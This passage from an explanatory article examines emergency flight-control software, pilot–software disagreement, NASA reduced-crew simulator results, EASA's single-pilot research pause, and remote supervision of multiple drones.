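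Just before the disconnection, the crew had selected a lower speed, and the autothrust had reduced the engines to 84 percent of their rated fan speed. Level flight needed about 95 percent. When the autothrust disconnected, the engines stayed at the lower setting for several seconds. Software that simply held the last pitch and thrust would have kept this temporary setting, and the aircraft would have slowly lost speed or height. The software would have needed stored values for level flight at that weight and altitude.

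Rushby notes that this kind of best-effort flying falls outside standard certification, which asks engineers to prove that a system works within stated conditions. He warns that it must not become a "getout" or a "trap". It would be a getout if manufacturers used the emergency mode to excuse weaknesses in the normal one, and a trap if it could start by mistake, as Autoland seems to have done over Austin. A mode that starts with two healthy pilots aboard would also need a stronger justification than Autoland did. The best one is that the software would hold the aircraft steady only until a pilot was ready to take over.

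### When the person and the software disagree

Rushby also wants a best-effort controller to take part in crew resource management, the practice of sharing tasks and listening to every opinion in the cockpit. It might offer to hold the aircraft straight and level while the pilots look for the fault. It might also have to tell them that they have shut down the wrong engine, as the crew of TransAsia 235 did.

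Most research on explaining the output of artificial intelligence assumes a neutral listener who only needs to hear the reasons. Rushby points out that people in an emergency are often fixed on a wrong idea. His example is Air India flight 855, a Boeing 747 lost off Mumbai in 1978. The captain's attitude indicator had stuck showing a right bank, so he rolled the aircraft to the left until it fell into the sea. Repeating "bank angle" to him might have achieved little, because his own instrument seemed to confirm his belief. An effective message would have addressed that false belief by telling him that his indicator did not match the other two.

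Rushby says the software needs a model of what the pilot believes to choose such a message. It would diagnose a mistaken belief as it would a fault in the aircraft, by looking for the belief that best explains the pilot's actions. On Air France 447, the pilot reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which was evidence that the pilot feared the aircraft was flying too fast. The "Stall" warning contradicted that belief but didn't explain why it was wrong. Whether software could make this inference reliably within seconds is an open question.

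The software has to accept advice as well as give it, because sometimes the person is right. Rushby cites Qantas 32, whose crew rightly distrusted parts of the A380's automated guidance.

High reliability alone does not settle disputes between a pilot and the software. Suppose that in emergencies each is wrong about a yes-or-no question on the aircraft's condition one time in 100, independently of the other. When they disagree, exactly one is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. If the software is wrong only one time in 1,000 and the pilot's error rate stays the same, the software is right in about 91 percent of disagreements. A rule that the software always prevails would then override a correct pilot in about one of every 11 disagreements.

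Independent evidence is a better way to decide whether a stall warning is correct. In the last seconds of Air France 447, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, while moving over the ground at 107 knots. It was therefore falling at about 45 degrees below the horizontal, with its nose 16 degrees above it. If wind is ignored, the air was meeting the wing at the sum of those angles, about 61 degrees, which is far beyond any stalling angle. This calculation uses no airspeed reading, and earlier in the fall it could have confirmed the stall warning while the warning was stopping and starting.

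Rushby suggests building checks of this kind into separate monitors that would compare the flight with written safety rules, such as those in the FAA's handbooks. He expects checking to be much easier than flying. But the monitors, like those in run-time assurance, would depend on a correct state estimate, and he acknowledges that false alarms would be dangerous as well as annoying. He presents the approach as plausible but in need of research.

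### Taking one pilot out of the simulator

Manufacturers' plans for smaller crews would make handovers more frequent. In reduced-crew operations, one of two pilots rests during the cruise while the other flies. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, describes single-pilot operations, in which the only pilot aboard has help from advanced automation, ground operators or both.

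NASA and the FAA tested what happens without that help. Thirty-six airline pilots, paired into 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, with a live controller and simulated storms. The cockpit was standard, so the experiment measured the effect of removing a pilot without adding anything to compensate.

One fault gave unreliable airspeed, as on Air France 447. Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, analysed the crews' responses. Sarter and colleagues report how many crews noticed a light showing that the airspeed readings disagreed before a more obvious alarm, such as the overspeed clacker, went off:

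| Crew | Noticed the disagreement first |
|---|---|
| Two pilots | 67% |
| Two pilots, one resting | 56% |
| One pilot | 33% |

This order is expected, since a second pilot spends more time watching the secondary instruments. But the groups were small. The percentages match six, five and three out of nine. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between two-pilot and single-pilot crews about one time in six. Even among the full crews, a third missed the light.

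*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) gives fuller results for an electrical fault. The shaft driving the left generator broke, and the remaining generator could not carry the whole load. Several warning lights came on at once. The most important checklist, called DRIVE, disconnects the generator from the engine to prevent further damage and possibly a fire. Two other checklists matched other lights but did not disconnect the generator. Six crews of each type faced the failure.

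| Crew | Chose DRIVE first | Completed DRIVE before landing | Average time to start a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | About 100 s |
| Two pilots, one resting | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 241 s |
| One pilot | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 100 s |

Most of the delay for the crews with a resting pilot came from the design of the test. The resting captain, who could neither see nor hear the cockpit, returned two minutes after the alert, and all but one of these crews waited for him before starting a checklist. Briefing him then took about another 20 seconds. Air France 447, an A330, was already in a fully developed stall and passing 31,500 feet two minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

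The electrical fault also caused the aircraft to switch off equipment automatically, without alerting the pilots, to protect the remaining generator. The order varied with the electrical load. This intermittently stopped the units that supply air to the cabin, and unless someone kept checking and resetting them, the cabin slowly lost pressure, as it did on 7 of the 18 flights. Three of those seven flights had a single pilot, and none of those pilots put on an oxygen mask. One lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the fault that he ran no checklist.

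Even so, *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that every crew in the study landed safely. Lone pilots coped by dropping tasks, which led to errors and omissions, but two-pilot crews also made errors. In *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, Faulhaber had 14 pilots fly approaches in an A320 simulator and similarly found that the workload of flying alone was a problem mainly when something went wrong.

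The pilots in the NASA study generally called single-pilot flying unacceptable, though airline pilots have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit. They were more open to letting one pilot rest, partly because it could reduce fatigue. One said it would be acceptable if the resting pilot could return within 90 seconds. The captain of Air France 447 returned 52 seconds after his colleague first called him, too late to make sense of the situation. The researchers described today's automation as "strong, silent and yet brittle", and said that more automation of the same kind would not make smaller crews workable.

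### EASA's answer on smaller crews

In Europe, manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. As part of that research, EASA used experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 to examine workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and during failures.

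In June 2025, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* reported EASA's conclusion that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits and within the limits of the research. EASA's main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as using the toilet.

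The evidence did not meet EASA's standard of at least today's level of safety, but this does not prove that a smaller crew would be more dangerous. The agency has since shifted its rulemaking to new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, including systems that monitor alertness and reduce workload. It says that such a "smart cockpit" might eventually support other arrangements if data from normal two-pilot flights prove its benefit.

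European crew rules have therefore not changed. EASA says that commercial flights need two pilots at the controls on every turbojet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Under instrument flight rules or at night, only a turboprop with nine seats or fewer may fly with one pilot. US airlines must also have at least two pilots on every flight.

### A pilot at the end of a radio link

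A remote pilot has the same problems as a resting pilot and some new ones, including delay. If the link passes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from the aircraft to the ground, and the pilot's command takes as long to return. An aircraft rolling at 20 degrees per second would roll about 10 degrees between sending a picture and receiving a reply, even if the pilot reacted instantly. Late corrections can make a swing larger, as the slow engines did on United 232. A direct radio link is much faster, but its range is limited.

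Because of this delay, the onboard software has to keep the aircraft stable itself. A person on the ground can choose a runway or approve a diversion over a slow link, but should not have to prevent an imminent stall.

The link to the remote pilot can also fail completely, possibly from the same cause as the emergency. An airliner's autopilot can disconnect because a pilot is at the controls to take over. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link has no such backup, so its software must never stop trying to fly the aircraft. The software also needs a rule for a link that fails halfway through a handover. The safest rule is probably for the software to keep control until it receives the remote pilot's confirmation, and to take control back if the signal disappears.

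Remote pilots also cannot feel the aircraft or inspect it in person, so they know only what its sensors and cameras transmit. The crew of United 1175 felt vibration in the controls, and the second officer of Qantas 32 went into the cabin to investigate the leak. Physical sensations do not always help, though. On Air France 447, the noise and shaking may have strengthened the pilot's belief that he was flying too fast, and someone looking only at the altitude, pitch and descent rate might have recognised the stall sooner.

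Developers plan to give each remote pilot several aircraft. According to an undated article by NBAA, a US business aviation association, Wisk expects a ground operator to supervise up to three of its self-flying air taxis. David Oord of Wisk says the software will handle routine tasks so the operator can concentrate on larger decisions. Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, already had one person monitoring up to six aircraft in the United States and more than 20 in other countries. Jon Hanlon of Zipline says its drones handle their own faults with prepared responses, and that the person steps in for matters beyond a single aircraft, such as a change in the weather.

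Regulators have mostly dealt with such plans case by case. The standard US rules for small drones, Part 107, allow a person to fly only one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver, and larger delivery operations need separate approvals. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights need no prior permission. Operators of medium-risk flights, which include most flights beyond the pilot's sight, normally have to assess the dangers and obtain authorisation. Drones that carry passengers are in the highest-risk category, which requires both the aircraft and its operator to be certified, much as in ordinary aviation.

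### Three aircraft and one supervisor

Whether one person can supervise three aircraft depends on how often two of them need help at once. Suppose each aircraft needs a person's full attention 0.5 percent of the time, or three minutes in every ten hours. If these needs arise independently, and p is 0.005, the chance that at least two aircraft need help at a given moment is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000075,

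or 0.0075 percent. If the three aircraft flew day and night for a year, this would add up to about 39 minutes.

The number rises quickly with the size of the group. It is about 0.037 percent with six aircraft and about 0.45 percent with 20, which is 60 times the figure for three.

This calculation assumes that the three aircraft run into trouble independently, which is doubtful, because a storm, radio jamming or a fault in shared software can affect all of them together. Suppose that each aircraft still needs help 0.5 percent of the time, but that 0.1 percent comes from events that affect all three. At least two then need help together about 0.105 percent of the time, 14 times as often as if their emergencies were independent. Each aircraft is as reliable as before, so a company that tested them one at a time would not detect the increase.

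This is a particular concern for the division of work that Hanlon describes, in which software handles faults within each aircraft and people handle the weather. The problems left for people are then the ones most likely to affect several aircraft at once.

Companies could keep spare supervisors on duty, as some airlines keep reserve crews, and limit how many aircraft they send into the same area. They could also assign each supervisor aircraft in different places, so that a local storm would be less likely to affect all of them at once, though a software fault still could.

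### What to hold steady, and what to report

The NASA results roughly indicate how long the software should be able to fly unaided. The slowest crew with two pilots in their seats took 226 seconds to start its first checklist, and the slowest with one pilot resting took 516 seconds. On that evidence, the software should hold the aircraft steady for at least four minutes for a pilot at the controls and about nine for one who has been resting. For a remote supervisor who first has to spend three minutes on another aircraft, it should do so for about seven. These figures are only starting points, because each group had six crews and a crew may start a checklist without understanding the fault.

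During that time, the software has to keep the wings level, maintain suitable pitch and thrust, and avoid terrain and other traffic. It may also have to manage more than the flight path. In the NASA simulator, for example, an aircraft was losing cabin pressure while flying perfectly level.

Some emergencies leave no time to wait for a remote pilot to respond. US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the water about three and a half minutes after it hit geese, and a drone with a failing battery may have even less time. In these emergencies, the software has to start carrying out its best plan, which the pilot can then change, rather than keep the aircraft circling until someone answers.

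The person taking over also needs a short account of the situation. A crew technique that Sarter and colleagues describe could serve as a model. The captain first takes the aircraft and the radios and leaves the other work to the first officer. After stabilising the aircraft, the captain explains how the situation looks, then asks what the first officer is finding. The last step invites a second opinion before both pilots settle on the same mistake. For Air France 447, a similar message from the software might have contained the following:

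| What the pilot needs to know | Possible message |
|---|---|
| What has failed | Airspeed readings unreliable; attitude and engine readings good |
| What the software is doing | Holding wings level, with pitch and thrust set for level flight |
| What protection is missing | No stall protection |
| How long this can continue | No immediate limit; storm area ahead |
| What the pilot must do | Confirm before taking control; choose a heading |

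The message should also list what the software or another pilot has already done. In one NASA run, the pilot who was flying did not say which checklist items he had completed, and the returning pilot wrongly assumed that the rest were done too. The list should also include any equipment that the aircraft switched off by itself, as happened on the 737.

The displays should hide anything calculated from rejected data until the data are reliable again. On Air France 447, that would have removed the crossbars that were directing the pilot to climb. Other alerts should wait unless they require immediate action, because a continuous alarm makes even a clear message hard to take in. If one supervisor has three aircraft in the same storm, each message must include a response deadline so the supervisor can decide which aircraft to help first.
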